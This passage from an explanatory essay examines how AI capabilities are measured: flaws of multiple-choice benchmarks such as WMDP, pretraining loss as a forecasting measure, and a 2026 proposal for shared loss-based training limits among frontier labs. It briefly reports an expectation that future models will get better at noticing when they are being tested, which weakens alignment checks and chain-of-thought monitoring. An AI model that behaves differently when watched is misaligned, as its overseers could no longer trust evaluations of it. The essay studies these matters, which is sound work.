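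The researchers then trained every model on the same data, about 100,000 multiple-choice questions for MMLU and about 600,000 mathematics examples for GSM8K. The gap shrank to half a point on each benchmark, which was not statistically significant. Older models gained the most, and some rose from chance to well above it.

Leaked test questions probably don't explain the newer models' lead. On cloze versions of ARC and HellaSwag, newer models were no better than older ones. On the same questions in the lettered format, they led by 12 points on ARC and 11 on HellaSwag. A model that had memorised the answers should have had an advantage in both formats.

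The extra practice also changed the rankings. Before it, the Qwen 1.5 models beat the Llama 2 models at a given level of compute, while every Pythia model scored at chance on MMLU, so the scores showed no benefit from making Pythia larger. After equal practice, all three families followed nearly the same curve.

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues don't regard this kind of training as cheating, and doubt that anyone could prevent it. They recommend giving all models the same preparation before comparing them. This would make scores from different developers much easier to compare, and the trend easier to extrapolate. But evaluators would need permission to train each model, which outsiders often don't have when a company keeps the weights private.

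### Recognising an answer and producing one

People who use a model rarely give it four possible answers, one of which is guaranteed to be right. Chandak and colleagues tested an alternative called answer matching, in which the model gets only the question and writes its own answer. A second model then checks whether that answer means the same thing as the reference answer. This is usually easier than judging whether an answer is correct without a reference.

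They first tried it on hard problems from MATH, a set of competition mathematics questions whose answers software can check. They measured how closely several marking methods agreed with the software's verdict on each answer that a 7-billion-parameter model wrote. They used Scott's π, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

| Method of marking | Agreement with the true result |
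|---|---|
| Answer matching by a 1.7-billion-parameter model | 0.97 |
| A 671-billion-parameter model judging without the reference answer | 0.72 |
| Multiple choice, with each option judged true or false separately | 0.43 |
| Ordinary multiple choice | 0.26 |
| Cloze | 0.07 |

In 85% of the cases where ordinary multiple-choice scoring was wrong, the model got credit for a problem it failed to solve without the options.

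The cloze result is awkward because cloze questions gave the smoother scaling curves. A likely reason for the result is that a cloze test leaves no room to work through a problem, which competition problems require. Cloze scores may still be a fair measure of factual recall, but as the y-axis for a reasoning task they could be easy to forecast and almost unrelated to what the model can do.

Chandak and colleagues also applied answer matching to MMLU-Pro and to GPQA-Diamond, a set of very hard science questions. People who graded the written answers agreed with good matching models about as often as with each other. On GPQA-Diamond, accuracy fell by more than 20% when the options were removed, and several models changed places in the rankings. Answer matching cost no more overall than multiple choice, because models wrote longer responses when they had options.

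The method needs questions that make sense without options and have a single correct answer. Keeping only such questions removed more than half of the original set and left a larger share in science and mathematics. The paper doesn't test whether a model could fool the matcher with vague answers or several answers at once.

### WMDP, a proxy for dangerous knowledge

These problems matter more when a test score is used as a proxy for danger. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) introduced the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, a set of 4,157 four-option questions on biology, cybersecurity and chemistry. It was meant to provide a public measure of hazardous knowledge, because most existing tests were private, and a way to compare unlearning methods, which remove knowledge from a trained model. Experts started from threat models and wrote questions about knowledge that precedes,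 resembles or is part of hazardous knowledge, then removed anything they considered sensitive.

Li and colleagues argue that a model with a low score probably lacks the knowledge to help with an attack, but that a model with a high score isn't necessarily dangerous, since it may be unable to combine what it knows into a workable sequence of steps. They also tested two models on 122 biology questions that they had withheld as too sensitive. The models scored about as well on these as on the public questions, both before and after unlearning. This supports using a proxy, but both sets of questions were written through the same process, so any shortcuts they shared would have produced the same match.

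O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, found that a model can score 46% on the biology questions by always choosing the longest option. They then showed three larger models the options without the questions. All three picked the right answer on 405 of the 1,273 questions, or 32%. Three people guessing independently at random would all be right on about 20.

The researchers treated the other 868 questions as a more robust test. They also made a cloze version from 1,076 questions in the full set, leaving out those that depend on seeing the options, such as ones with "all of the above". The cloze version is the closest of their tests to an open-answer format, but the model still only ranks prewritten answers.

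They ran these tests on models with 6.9 billion parameters that they had trained from scratch, one on ordinary data and another on data without documents with terms linked to hazardous biology. The table also includes a popular open model for comparison. Guessing would score 25% in every column.

| Model | All questions | Shortcut questions | Robust questions | Cloze |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on ordinary data | 52.8% | 73.3% | 43.2% | 36.3% |
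| Trained on filtered data | 39.9% | 49.1% | 34.7% | about chance |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 72.4% | 89.1% | 64.6% | 46.3% |

The model trained on filtered data keeps more than half of the other model's margin over chance on the full benchmark, but almost none on the cloze version. Most likely, many of its remaining correct answers on the full benchmark came from shortcuts. Some shortcuts probably remain even in the robust set, which includes every question that at least one of the three larger models failed to guess.

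But a model may still use knowledge to answer the questions labeled "shortcut". Filtering the data lowered the score on those questions by 24 points, compared with 9 on the robust ones. Either knowing some biology makes guessing easier, or many of these questions are also easy for a model that knows the subject.

O'Brien and colleagues also tested whether filtering had only left a model unfamiliar with the multiple-choice format. They trained the ordinary model and a more lightly filtered one on nearly 99,000 multiple-choice examples. Both gained about two points on the robust questions, and the gap between them stayed at about ten points, so the filtered model did seem to have less knowledge.

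A low score of this kind reflects only what the model remembers. On a separate biology test, models trained on filtered data did well when the prompt included a passage containing the answer, so a search tool could restore much of what the filtering had removed.

WMDP is still a standard measure in research on unlearning. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026), for instance, measures how much two models have forgotten by their accuracy on WMDP's biology and cybersecurity questions. On the full question set, a drop in accuracy could mean that a model has lost knowledge, the ability to use shortcuts, or both.

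### Scores near the ceiling

A benchmark is saturated when the best models score so close to the maximum that it can hardly distinguish them or measure further progress. Ho and Berg (2025) reviewed the biology tests that AI companies reported in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*. By June 2025, most public benchmarks, including WMDP's biology questions, were saturated, and models clearly outscored human experts, whom they had mostly trailed in early 2023. A company that had set its danger threshold at expert level would have seen one model after another pass it without learning how much the risk had grown.

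One remedy is to write harder questions, and another is to require more consistent answers to easy ones. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) takes the second approach. It isn't multiple choice, but it shows how much a high score can hide. Its 544 short questions about text and images are arranged in 136 families of four close variants. The questions are easy for people, and the researchers built them from questions that at least one model had got wrong.

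They put each question to 18 models six times. The best five answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. The margins of error were about 1.5 points either way, too wide to rank most of these models with confidence. The researchers then estimated how often a model would be right on four tries at each of the four variants, 16 answers in all:

consistency = the product, over the four variants, of C(c, 4) / C(6, 4)

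Here c is the number of correct answers out of six, and C(c, 4) is the number of ways to choose four of them. If a model fails only one try at one variant, it gets 23 of 24 answers right, but the family scores 5/15, or one third. On this measure the top five averaged 86%. Claude Opus 5.5 was 6.6 points behind GPT-6.2 Astra on single tries, but 29.4 points behind on consistency.

If each answer had an independent 3% chance of being wrong, a model would get all 16 right only about 61% of the time. The top models did better than that because their mistakes tended to fall on the same few questions.

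GPT-6.2 Astra scored 98% on single tries, 92% when all 16 answers had to be right, and 100% when only one of the 16 had to be. Which figure matters for safety depends on the threat model. Someone who can check the answers and try again needs only one success, whereas a single mistake can ruin a long attack. None of these percentages measures how often the model errs in everyday use, because Kelly and colleagues chose questions that models had previously got wrong.

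### Why evaluators still use multiple choice

Multiple-choice tests are cheap to run and mark, and other researchers can easily repeat them. Ho and Berg point out that benchmarks with automatic marking are the only biology evaluations that outsiders can easily compare across companies and over time. Companies often describe their other tests too briefly for anyone else to interpret the results. Chandak and colleagues suggest reporting multiple-choice scores next to answer matching, since a model that does well only when another model marks its work may be producing wrong answers that the marker accepts.

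Multiple-choice tests are most useful for showing that a model lacks an ability. Guessing, practice and recognition all raise scores, so a model that still scores near chance probably lacks the knowledge. Ho and Berg say a poor score on a biology benchmark is a good sign that a model adds little risk, but they call a good score "highly ambiguous".

Even a poor score is reassuring only if the model can handle the multiple-choice format, answers as well as it can, and won't have a search tool that supplies the knowledge it lacks. Evaluators can check the first condition with practice questions, as O'Brien and colleagues did. A scaling law for such a score could then help a developer estimate when its models will no longer score low enough to be reassuring and will need slower, more realistic tests.

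## Loss on web text: what the average measures and what it hides

Pretraining loss avoids many of the problems of multiple-choice scores. It doesn't depend on wrong options, lettered answers or a pass mark, and developers can measure it with almost no extra work, since pretraining already minimises it. Because loss is averaged over a huge amount of text, its curve is smooth, but a large improvement on a few tokens barely shows. Whether loss is a good y-axis depends on how closely this average tracks the abilities people care about, and the evidence on this is mixed.

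### Why the curve is smooth

Average loss can be measured precisely because every token gets a graded score and there are a great many tokens. Loss is measured in nats when it is calculated with natural logarithms. If the losses on single tokens are independent and have a standard deviation of 3 nats, the average over a million tokens has a standard error of 3/√1,000,000, or 0.003 nats. When a model gets half the answers right on a 1,000-question exam, its score has a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points, which can easily hide a real improvement.

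Tokens in real text are not independent, but averaging over more of them still makes the measured loss less noisy. Magnusson, Bhagia and colleagues (2023) measured one model's perplexity on 20 random samples of web text at each of several sample sizes for *Paloma*, a benchmark of how well models predict many kinds of text. The results varied less as the samples grew. Loss also leaves room for a better model to improve, unlike an exam on which many models can get a perfect score. It has a floor, the E in Hoffmann and colleagues' formula, but the curve approaches that floor gradually.

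Averaging can turn sudden changes into a smooth curve. *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tracked the loss on individual tokens, each in its own context, across more than 110 training runs with models of up to 6 billion parameters. The loss on a token typically stayed high at first, dropped over a short stretch of training, and then levelled off. It dropped at much the same point in runs with different random seeds.

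Let g be the shape of a typical drop, and let p(τ) be the share of tokens whose drop is centred on training step τ. The average loss L then falls at step a at a rate of roughly

−dL/da ≈ ∫ p(τ)·g(a − τ) dτ

The loss on a token drops in nearly the same way whether the model learns it early or late, so the shape of the overall loss curve depends mostly on p, the number of tokens the model learns at each stage. The model learns many tokens early and fewer and fewer later, and these numbers follow a power law. This is a promising explanation of why the overall loss follows a power law, but the pattern in the learning times still needs explaining. Wang and colleagues suggest that this pattern comes from the layered structure of language.

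A smooth loss curve is no evidence that a model learns smoothly. Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025), in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, looked for sudden improvements that the overall curve conceals. They trained a model to add three-digit numbers and grouped examples whose losses changed at the same times, which produced groups that corresponded to digit positions. When they also separated the changes by the direction in which the model's parameters were moving, they could pick out the skill of carrying a digit. The method needs snapshots from a past training run, so it can't forecast breakthroughs.

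### How little a rare ability moves the average

Suppose 0.1% of the tokens in a test text bear on some ability, and a model's loss on them falls from 4.0 to 1.0 nats. The typical probability it gives to the right token rises from about 2% to 37%. But the overall loss falls by only 0.001 × 3.0 = 0.003 nats, which is too little to stand out on the overall curve. Under the invented scaling law from the first section, a developer at 100 times the smallest compute budget would get the same fall by using about 3% more compute.

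The tokens that do move the average are mostly common ones. Magnusson and colleagues found that 5% of the entries in a model's vocabulary accounted for roughly half of its total loss. They also compared two Pythia models, with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters. The larger model had lower perplexity in every domain, but the smaller one was better at predicting between 8.5% and 32.1% of the vocabulary, depending on the source of the text, and especially the rarer entries. Those rarer entries may well include technical terms that matter for a dangerous skill.

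Xia, Artetxe and colleagues (2022), in *Training Trajectories of Language Models Across Scales*, examined which tokens improve as the average loss falls. They used training snapshots of OPT models with 125 million to 175 billion parameters, all trained on the same data. For each token in its context, they checked whether its perplexity was falling, flat or rising over the rest of training. The flat tokens were mainly punctuation and words such as prepositions and articles, which the models had learned early. The models got worse at predicting some tokens for a time, but larger models later improved again on many of these.

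When the researchers compared models at the same overall perplexity rather than the same compute, models of very different sizes were improving on much the same tokens. This supports using loss as a y-axis. Within one model family, models with the same average loss seem to have learned roughly the same things, though the average doesn't show what those things are.

Lower loss on a text doesn't always mean better understanding of it. Xia and colleagues generated text by favouring words to which a 125-million-parameter model gave a higher probability than a 30-billion-parameter model did. The text was grammatical but often made little sense, and larger models predicted it worse. But larger models were better at predicting strings of random tokens, perhaps because they adapt faster to the text they are given.

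### The choice of test text

A model's loss on web text depends on which text is used. Paloma measures loss on 585 domains from 18 sources, including newspaper sites, academic fields, programming languages and Reddit forums. Magnusson and colleagues trained six models with 1 billion parameters, each on about 150 billion tokens from a different popular training collection, and tested them on these domains.

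A model trained on C4, the web collection mentioned earlier, had a perplexity of 8,056 on papers from arXiv, a repository of scientific papers, but only in the low tens on other domains from the same source. The researchers suspect that it was trained on too little code and mathematical markup. More training did not always help. Between about 20 billion and 150 billion tokens, the C4 model got worse on 65 domains, and a model trained on a related web collection got worse on 43. Increasing model size helped more reliably. In the Pythia family, larger models did better on every domain, though the domain that gained most typically improved about twice as fast as the one that gained least.

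The averaging method also matters. If a model has a perplexity of 20 on each of 21 domains and 8,056 on a 22nd, all of equal size, the average of the 22 perplexities is 385. Averaging the losses first and then converting the result to a perplexity gives 26, so the bad domain is no longer obvious.

A developer worried about cyberattacks could measure loss on code or security reports instead of general web text. This would make the y-axis more relevant to the threat, since the tokens that matter would make up more of the average. But it would still measure how well a model predicts what people write about security, not how well it can break into a system.

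The test text also has to be new to the model. Near-copies of a test document in the training data make the model look better at predicting it. Magnusson and colleagues therefore checked the training data against most of their test texts and removed every document that shared a substantial paragraph with any of them. This removed at most 2.8% of any training collection. Outsiders can't do this for a company's model, so they have to use text written after its training data was collected.

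### Tokens, bytes and bits

Loss per token also depends on the tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens. A tokenizer that produces longer tokens leaves the model with fewer predictions to make, but each one covers more text and is usually harder. To compare models with different tokenizers, researchers convert the loss to bits per byte. A byte is a fixed unit of stored text, one character in plain English. The formula is

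bits per byte = loss per token in nats / (ln 2 × bytes per token)

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Loss per token, in nats | 2.0 | 2.3 |
| Perplexity per token | 7.4 | 10.0 |
| Bytes per token | 4 | 5 |
| Bits per byte | 0.72 | 0.66 |

Model B has a higher loss per token than model A but is the better predictor. On a million bytes of text, A's loss totals 500,000 nats over 250,000 tokens, while B's totals 460,000 nats over 200,000 tokens.

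Bits per byte is a good but inexact correction. A tokenizer can often split the same word in several ways, such as "rain" plus "ing" or "ra" plus "in" plus "ing", and the measure counts the probability of only one split. Magnusson and colleagues cite research showing that the resulting error is typically below 0.5%. But 0.5% of a loss of 2.3 nats is more than 0.01 nats, over three times the fall in loss in the rare-ability example.

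### Prediction as compression

The best theoretical argument for loss is that predicting text and compressing it are the same problem. Arithmetic coding can turn any predictor into a compressor by storing a token of probability p in about −log₂ p bits. A token with probability 1/4 takes 2 bits, and one with probability 1/1000 takes about 10. The sum of −log₂ p over all the tokens in a text is the model's loss on that text, measured in bits.

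A compressor can save space by using any regularity it finds. Grammar helps, and so does knowing the capital of Peru or being able to work out a sum before its answer appears. Every ability that makes text more predictable should therefore lower the loss on some text. We can't tell from this how large the reduction will be, and for a rare ability, as in the earlier example, it can be tiny.

In *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tested the idea on 31 public models from many organisations and 12 benchmarks of knowledge, programming and mathematics. They measured bits per character, which is similar to bits per byte, on recent web pages, computer code and mathematics papers. They gave every model the same amount of preceding text, about 1,900 tokens, because more context makes prediction easier.

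The average benchmark score rose almost in a straight line as bits per character fell. The correlation was −0.93, where −1 would be a perfect line, and the line's prediction of a model's average score was off by about 3 percentage points. The correlation was also strong for most individual benchmarks, including −0.95 on TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, and −0.89 on MMLU. The models differed in size, design, tokenizer and training data, so this is strong evidence that loss reflects something general about ability.

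The result depends on several choices. Huang and colleagues matched the text to the benchmark. The link was much weaker when they compared mathematics scores with compression of general web pages, or knowledge scores with compression of code. They left the Qwen models out of the mathematics fit because these seemed to have been trained on benchmark questions. They also considered only well-trained models, in which the abilities had already appeared. Each choice is reasonable, but a forecaster who doesn't yet know which ability will matter can't pick the matching text in advance.

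The straight line also seems to have depended partly on which models were tested. Xuyang, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Is Compression Really Linear with Code Intelligence?*, repeated the programming test with newer models that specialise in code and found no clear correlation. Part of the problem was formatting, because some models left blanks or placeholders where the code should have been. The researchers briefly trained every model on the same 4,995 examples, stopping once almost all of its answers contained usable code, and tested the models on a wider set of programming tasks.

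Bits per character then correlated strongly with the logarithm of the score (−0.956). Equal reductions in bits per character multiplied the score by a roughly constant factor instead of adding a constant number of points. A straight line fitted only to the raw scores of weaker models would therefore predict scores that are too low for stronger ones, and underestimating capability is the worse error in a safety forecast.

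### Loss thresholds

A correlation across finished models doesn't show whether loss itself matters or whether larger models do better at everything. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* separates the two by comparing models of different sizes at the same loss. The researchers trained models with 1.5 billion, 6 billion and 32 billion parameters on the same English and Chinese text with the same tokenizer, and tested snapshots from during training on 12 tasks. On each task, the results of all three models fell on one curve when plotted against loss, so a small model trained long enough to reach a large model's loss did as well as the large one. Xia and colleagues found the same pattern for the OPT models' average accuracy on 74 multiple-choice tasks from BIG-Bench.

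On eight of the 12 tasks, scores improved from the start as loss fell. On the other four, MMLU, a Chinese exam and two versions of GSM8K, scores stayed at chance until the loss reached about 2.2 and only then began to climb. The paper therefore defines an ability as emergent if models with a higher loss lack it and models with a lower loss have it:

score above chance = f(L) if L < η, and 0 otherwise

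where L is the loss, η is the threshold and f rises as L falls.

This helps explain past jumps more than it helps forecast new ones. The researchers also trained 28 smaller models on up to 500 billion tokens, and all of them stayed close to chance on the four hard tasks. Someone with only those models could have predicted when a larger one would reach a loss of 2.2, but not that its scores on these tasks would jump at that point.

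Other developers can't reuse the number either, because a different mixture of text or a different tokenizer would change it. It may also depend on how familiar the models are with the test. When Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues gave older models practice questions, MMLU scores rose at lower compute, and so presumably at a higher loss. Practice with multiple-choice questions can't fully explain the threshold, though, since GSM8K requires written answers and had the same one.

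### Equal loss with unequal results

Loss depends only on the probabilities a model outputs, and two models can compute the same probabilities in different ways. Liu, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream*, showed that this difference can matter. They generated artificial text from known rules so that they could calculate the lowest possible loss, which was 3.196 in one case. They then trained models to fill in missing words until the models' loss was close to that minimum. They tested how useful each model's internal representations were by training a simple classifier to recover hidden features of the sentence structure from them.

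| Model | Pretraining loss | Accuracy on task A | Accuracy on task B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 3.204 | 89.9% | 49.2% |
| Training designed to spoil other tasks | 3.206 | 83.1% | 42.3% |
| Look-up table of the true probabilities | 3.196 | 71.2% | 39.7% |

The look-up table has the best possible loss and the worst results, because it contains the right predictions and nothing else that the classifier can use. Even with ordinary training, larger models did better than smaller ones at almost the same loss, by 2.0 to 6.9 points depending on the text. Accuracy also kept rising after the loss stopped improving.

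These experiments were very different from training and using a frontier model. The text was artificial, the models were close to a minimum loss that models of real text have not reached, and the researchers tested them with a classifier instead of a prompt. The experiments prove that models with equal loss can differ in ability, but they don't show how often the difference matters in practice. The deliberately spoiled model still matters for safety policy because its developer changed what it was good for while barely changing its loss.

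A more ordinary cause of differences is the training data. Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs on the Line*, used more than 6,000 model snapshots to study how loss on general text relates to loss on the correct answers of benchmark questions. The relation usually followed a shifted power law:

task loss ≈ K·(text loss − E_text)^κ + E_task

where K and κ are fitted constants and the two Es are the lowest losses that a model can reach with that training data. Changing the model's size, the length of its context or the optimiser settings made almost no difference to the curve. Changing the tokenizer made little. Even replacing the usual transformer architecture with Mamba, a very different design, barely moved it. Changing the training data moved it a lot, as three Llama models with 417 million parameters show. All the figures below are losses, so lower is better.

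| Training data | Average over five text collections | Average over five tasks | MMLU | HellaSwag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu (educational web pages) | 3.58 | 4.04 | 2.24 | 3.02 |
| C4 (general web pages) | 3.58 | 4.78 | 5.33 | 2.95 |
| The Pile (mixed sources, copyrighted text removed) | 3.41 | 4.68 | 4.46 | 3.26 |

The first two models predict general text equally well, but the one trained on educational pages (FineWeb-Edu) is far better on MMLU and slightly worse on HellaSwag. The Pile model has the lowest text loss of the three, but its average task loss is well above the FineWeb-Edu model's. Ranking these models by text loss would therefore pick the wrong one for exam questions.

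Huang and colleagues found a tight link across models with different training data. Their finding and this one are probably both right, though they seem to conflict. Their 31 models differed greatly in overall strength, and most developers of general models train on broad mixtures that overlap substantially. The models in the table are the same size, and each was trained on only one collection, so the effect of the data is easier to see.

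Later research mostly supports loss as a guide to capability when the data is similar. *Small-Scale Experiments* calls this pattern the perplexity-capability correspondence and uses it to compare model designs on fixed data. The paper predicts that studies which vary the data will need other methods. In *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026), models of several sizes, trained with different ways of stretching a limited supply of text, all fell on one curve of task performance against bits per byte. *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining* (2026) reports that loss and task results pointed to much the same best batch size (the amount of text a model processes before each update), although the task results were noisier.

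The link between loss and task performance can disappear when the task is very different from the training text. *How Well Do Large-Scale Chemical Language Models Transfer to Downstream Tasks?* (2026) reviews research on models trained on molecules written as text. On some tasks, pretraining helped little or made the results worse, so a falling loss did not indicate progress on them.

### What happens after pretraining

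Post-training weakens the link further. *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (2026) varied weight decay, a training setting that keeps a model's parameters small, and then fine-tuned the models on reasoning tasks. Models with lower pretraining loss tended to do better. But in three of the five groups of models, some models with lower loss did worse after fine-tuning than others with higher loss, and the setting that gave the lowest loss did not always give the best final model.

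Fine-tuning can also erase differences between models. *Evaluating Federated Pre-Training* (2026) studied very small models, most of them trained on data split among several holders. Their perplexities ranged from 89 to 384, yet after full fine-tuning they scored very similarly on a set of language tasks, and their scores no longer followed the perplexity ranking. Perplexity predicted scores better when the researchers trained only the final layer. Models this weak are poor evidence about frontier systems, but it makes sense that pretraining loss becomes a weaker guide to a model's performance as developers change the model more after pretraining.

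Measuring loss again after post-training doesn't solve the problem. Huang and colleagues excluded fine-tuned models because these learn to predict answers to requests rather than arbitrary web text. A chat model could therefore have a higher loss on web text than its base model and still be much more useful, or more dangerous.

Loss is a good stand-in for general ability within one series of models, when the training data and tokenizer stay the same and post-training is light or follows the same recipe. A developer who changes any of these has to test the new models to find out what level of ability a given loss now corresponds to, even if the loss curve continues as forecast.

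## Pretraining loss as a common limit for frontier labs

In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that rival AI companies use pretraining loss to agree on when to stop and wait. This is a more demanding use of loss than research, where it mostly needs to rank models trained in similar ways. A common limit has to mean roughly the same thing at every company, and each company has a reason to stay within it. In the debate that followed, OpenAI and Anthropic both published loss curves they had kept private for years, so outsiders can check the arguments against data from frontier models.

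### What Pachocki proposed

Pachocki had already written in September that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep going at full speed for much longer, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*. Kahn (2026) recounts in *OpenAI chief scientist thinks ‘perplexity’ might be the key* that by late November, a proof of the Riemann hypothesis and a report on AI speeding up AI research had unsettled many people in the industry.

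In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) starts from the link between prediction and compression. He argues that most of modern AI's techniques for particular abilities harness intelligence that comes from one simpler process, training a compressor on a huge body of data. If better compression is also the main source of surprising new abilities, loss should show when to expect more of them. Pachocki thinks this would hold however much of the development work AI takes over.

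OpenAI measures the loss of each base model (the model after pretraining alone) on a fixed set of its own code that it keeps out of training. It has tracked loss since at least 2019 and has used internal code since GPT-3.5, according to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026). Private code is less likely than public web pages to slip into the training data, but OpenAI admits the test set is small.

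The table gives some of the results. The right-hand column converts each loss L into e^(−L), the typical probability (strictly, the geometric mean) that the model gives to the actual next token. The exact figures for the two newest models come from *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), published by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心.

| | Loss on OpenAI's code | Typical probability of the right token |
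|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 40% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 47% |
| Unreleased model, November 2026 | 0.732 | 48% |
| Where Pachocki expects new abilities | 0.68 to 0.70 | 50% to 51% |

Once the loss reached about 0.76, OpenAI's models began to solve open problems in mathematics. The table shows a rise from 40% to 47% between GPT-4 and a model that can do this, and it would be hard to guess the difference in ability from those figures.

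Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" between 0.68 and 0.70, but he doesn't know what they will be and says that developers may not be testing for them today. He also expects the main methods of checking a model's alignment to get worse, and models to become better at noticing when someone is testing them.

In a paragraph that Davidmanheim (2026) reproduces in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, the essay asks developers to agree in advance on how to evaluate such models and how to attack one another's safety cases, the structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use. It also asks them there to adopt common limits, "based on perplexity and other measurements", and not to cross the first limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI reaches a concrete milestone. Pachocki's example of a milestone is a successor to chain-of-thought monitors,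 which look for signs of misbehaviour in the reasoning a model writes down.

Since a lower loss is better, a limit of this kind would be a floor. The paragraph gives no value for the initial floor, and OpenAI employees who defended it online said it was not yet a specific proposal.

On 30 November OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, published a broader version. They want limits on how far AI may exceed people. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that companies would need safeguards in place before each step up. The limits could loosen as safety techniques improve and people become more capable. Altman and Brockman argue that even a perfectly aligned system could be beyond human control if it were vastly beyond human understanding (quoted in Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence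 to Keep Humans in Control*). They also wrote that OpenAI had paused the training and evaluation of its top models in September, and that the pause had hurt its competitive position. The Rupture Brief points out that they name no outside body to verify any of this in their essay.

Loss fits this second version less well than the first. Altman and Brockman want to limit the distance between AI and people, but the loss scale doesn't show where human ability lies. Someone would have to work out how loss relates to human ability by testing what models at each loss can do.

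### The bend in OpenAI's curve

Two days after Pachocki's essay, METR published an analysis of his data. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, plotted the loss of 13 OpenAI models against their release dates and fitted two straight lines that meet at a breakpoint:

L(t) = L₀ − 0.022·(t − t₀) before t₀, and L₀ − 0.156·(t − t₀) after it

where t is the date in years, t₀ is the breakpoint and L₀ is the loss at that point. The best breakpoint was February 2026. Since then the loss has fallen about seven times faster than it did from 2022 onwards. Other ways of fitting the trend give anything from four to ten times. The fit leaves out the unreleased model.

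The time available to agree on a limit depends heavily on which rate holds. Starting from the unreleased model's 0.732, OpenAI would reach 0.70 in about two and a half months at the faster rate, and 0.68 in four. At the slower rate, it would reach 0.70 in about a year and a half, and 0.68 in nearly two and a half years. The companies would find it very hard to negotiate, test and verify an agreement in four months.

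The x-axis is calendar time, so neither line is a scaling law. In *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, Raschka (2026) would like to see the same plot against training compute. That would show how much of the fall came from OpenAI's larger training runs and how much came from better methods. Without that plot, people have interpreted the bend in several ways.

One reading is that research has sped up. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) takes the data as further evidence that AI progress is accelerating and will probably continue to. It notes that the loss hardly changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, then began to fall quickly with GPT-5.3. If AI tools are now helping to improve pretraining, the loss could keep falling at this rate or fall even faster.

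OpenAI may also have collected several years of improvements at once. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026) notes that Brockman described a model code-named Spud, from around March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition together. By most accounts, OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining in the previous two years. Once it fixed the problem, it could apply the accumulated research and then train larger models on computing power it already had. gw doesn't claim to be certain of this, but calls it the null hypothesis that other explanations should have to beat. If it is right, the steep line will last only until OpenAI has used up the backlog.

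The bend could also be partly an artefact of the measurement, a worry raised by the philosopher Toby Ord. Newer models train on more code, so a test made of code may exaggerate their general progress. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and measure, provide some evidence against this. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov calculated the losses of the base models behind 19 of them on code, web text and a mixture of other material, all written after the models' training data ends. The three sets of losses correlated strongly, which suggests that code is a reasonable sample of text in general, although none of the 19 models is on OpenAI's curve.

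OpenAI switched to a new tokenizer with GPT-4o, which might also distort the curve, since it isn't clear that the published figures correct for the change. If the new tokenizer produces longer tokens, the losses of GPT-4o and later models would look too high next to GPT-4's. That would make the early part of the curve look too flat and the contrast with 2026 too sharp. But the switch happened in 2024, so it can't by itself explain a fall that began two years later.

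Anthropic's curve, published on 4 December, helps to choose between these readings. Its loss fell from 0.313 for Claude 1 in March 2023 to 0.250 for Mythos Preview in April 2026, or about 0.020 a year. An unreleased model reached 0.225 in November, a fall of about 0.043 a year, roughly twice the earlier rate. This comparison may overstate the change because it mixes released and unreleased models. METR also sees a faster fall at Anthropic in 2026, but one less distinct than OpenAI's. It suggests this is partly because OpenAI's loss had been relatively flat beforehand, while Anthropic's had kept falling.

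That pattern fits gw's explanation well. If research had sped up sevenfold everywhere, Anthropic's curve should have bent much more than it did. A smaller acceleration at both companies is still likely, and would be important if it lasted, but extending OpenAI's steep line probably gives too early a date for reaching 0.68.

### Why the capability indices did not bend

If a lower loss means a more capable model, a sevenfold change in the rate should show up in other measures. It doesn't appear in the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which turns a model's results on many benchmarks into one score, or in a similar index that METR maintains.

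*METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), from the Swedish news site Techkoll, describes a possible explanation published on 5 December by three METR researchers, Megan Kinniment, Manish Shetty and Brian Goodrich, for the gap between OpenAI's perplexity and the capability measures. Loss measures how well a model predicts one token at a time, but a model can write thousands of tokens while solving a problem, and models differ in how much they gain from doing so. Both indices let a model use output tokens flexibly, so they also measure this second skill. The balance between the two skills has varied among OpenAI's models.

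Suppose, as an invented example, that better prediction added 2 points to an index in 2025 and better use of long outputs added 13. In 2026, better prediction added 9 points and better use of long outputs added 6. The index rose by 15 points in both years, although the contribution from better prediction, which loss reflects, more than quadrupled.

The researchers offer this as a hypothesis, in a format that METR reviews less thoroughly than its reports. An earlier mismatch in the opposite direction makes it more plausible. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds a speed-up around the time the first reasoning models appeared, when developers began to use much more reinforcement learning and to let models write out long chains of reasoning. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and the training strengthens behaviour that scores well. But an index based on WeirdML V2,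 a coding test that allows only five attempts and no outside tools, showed no speed-up.

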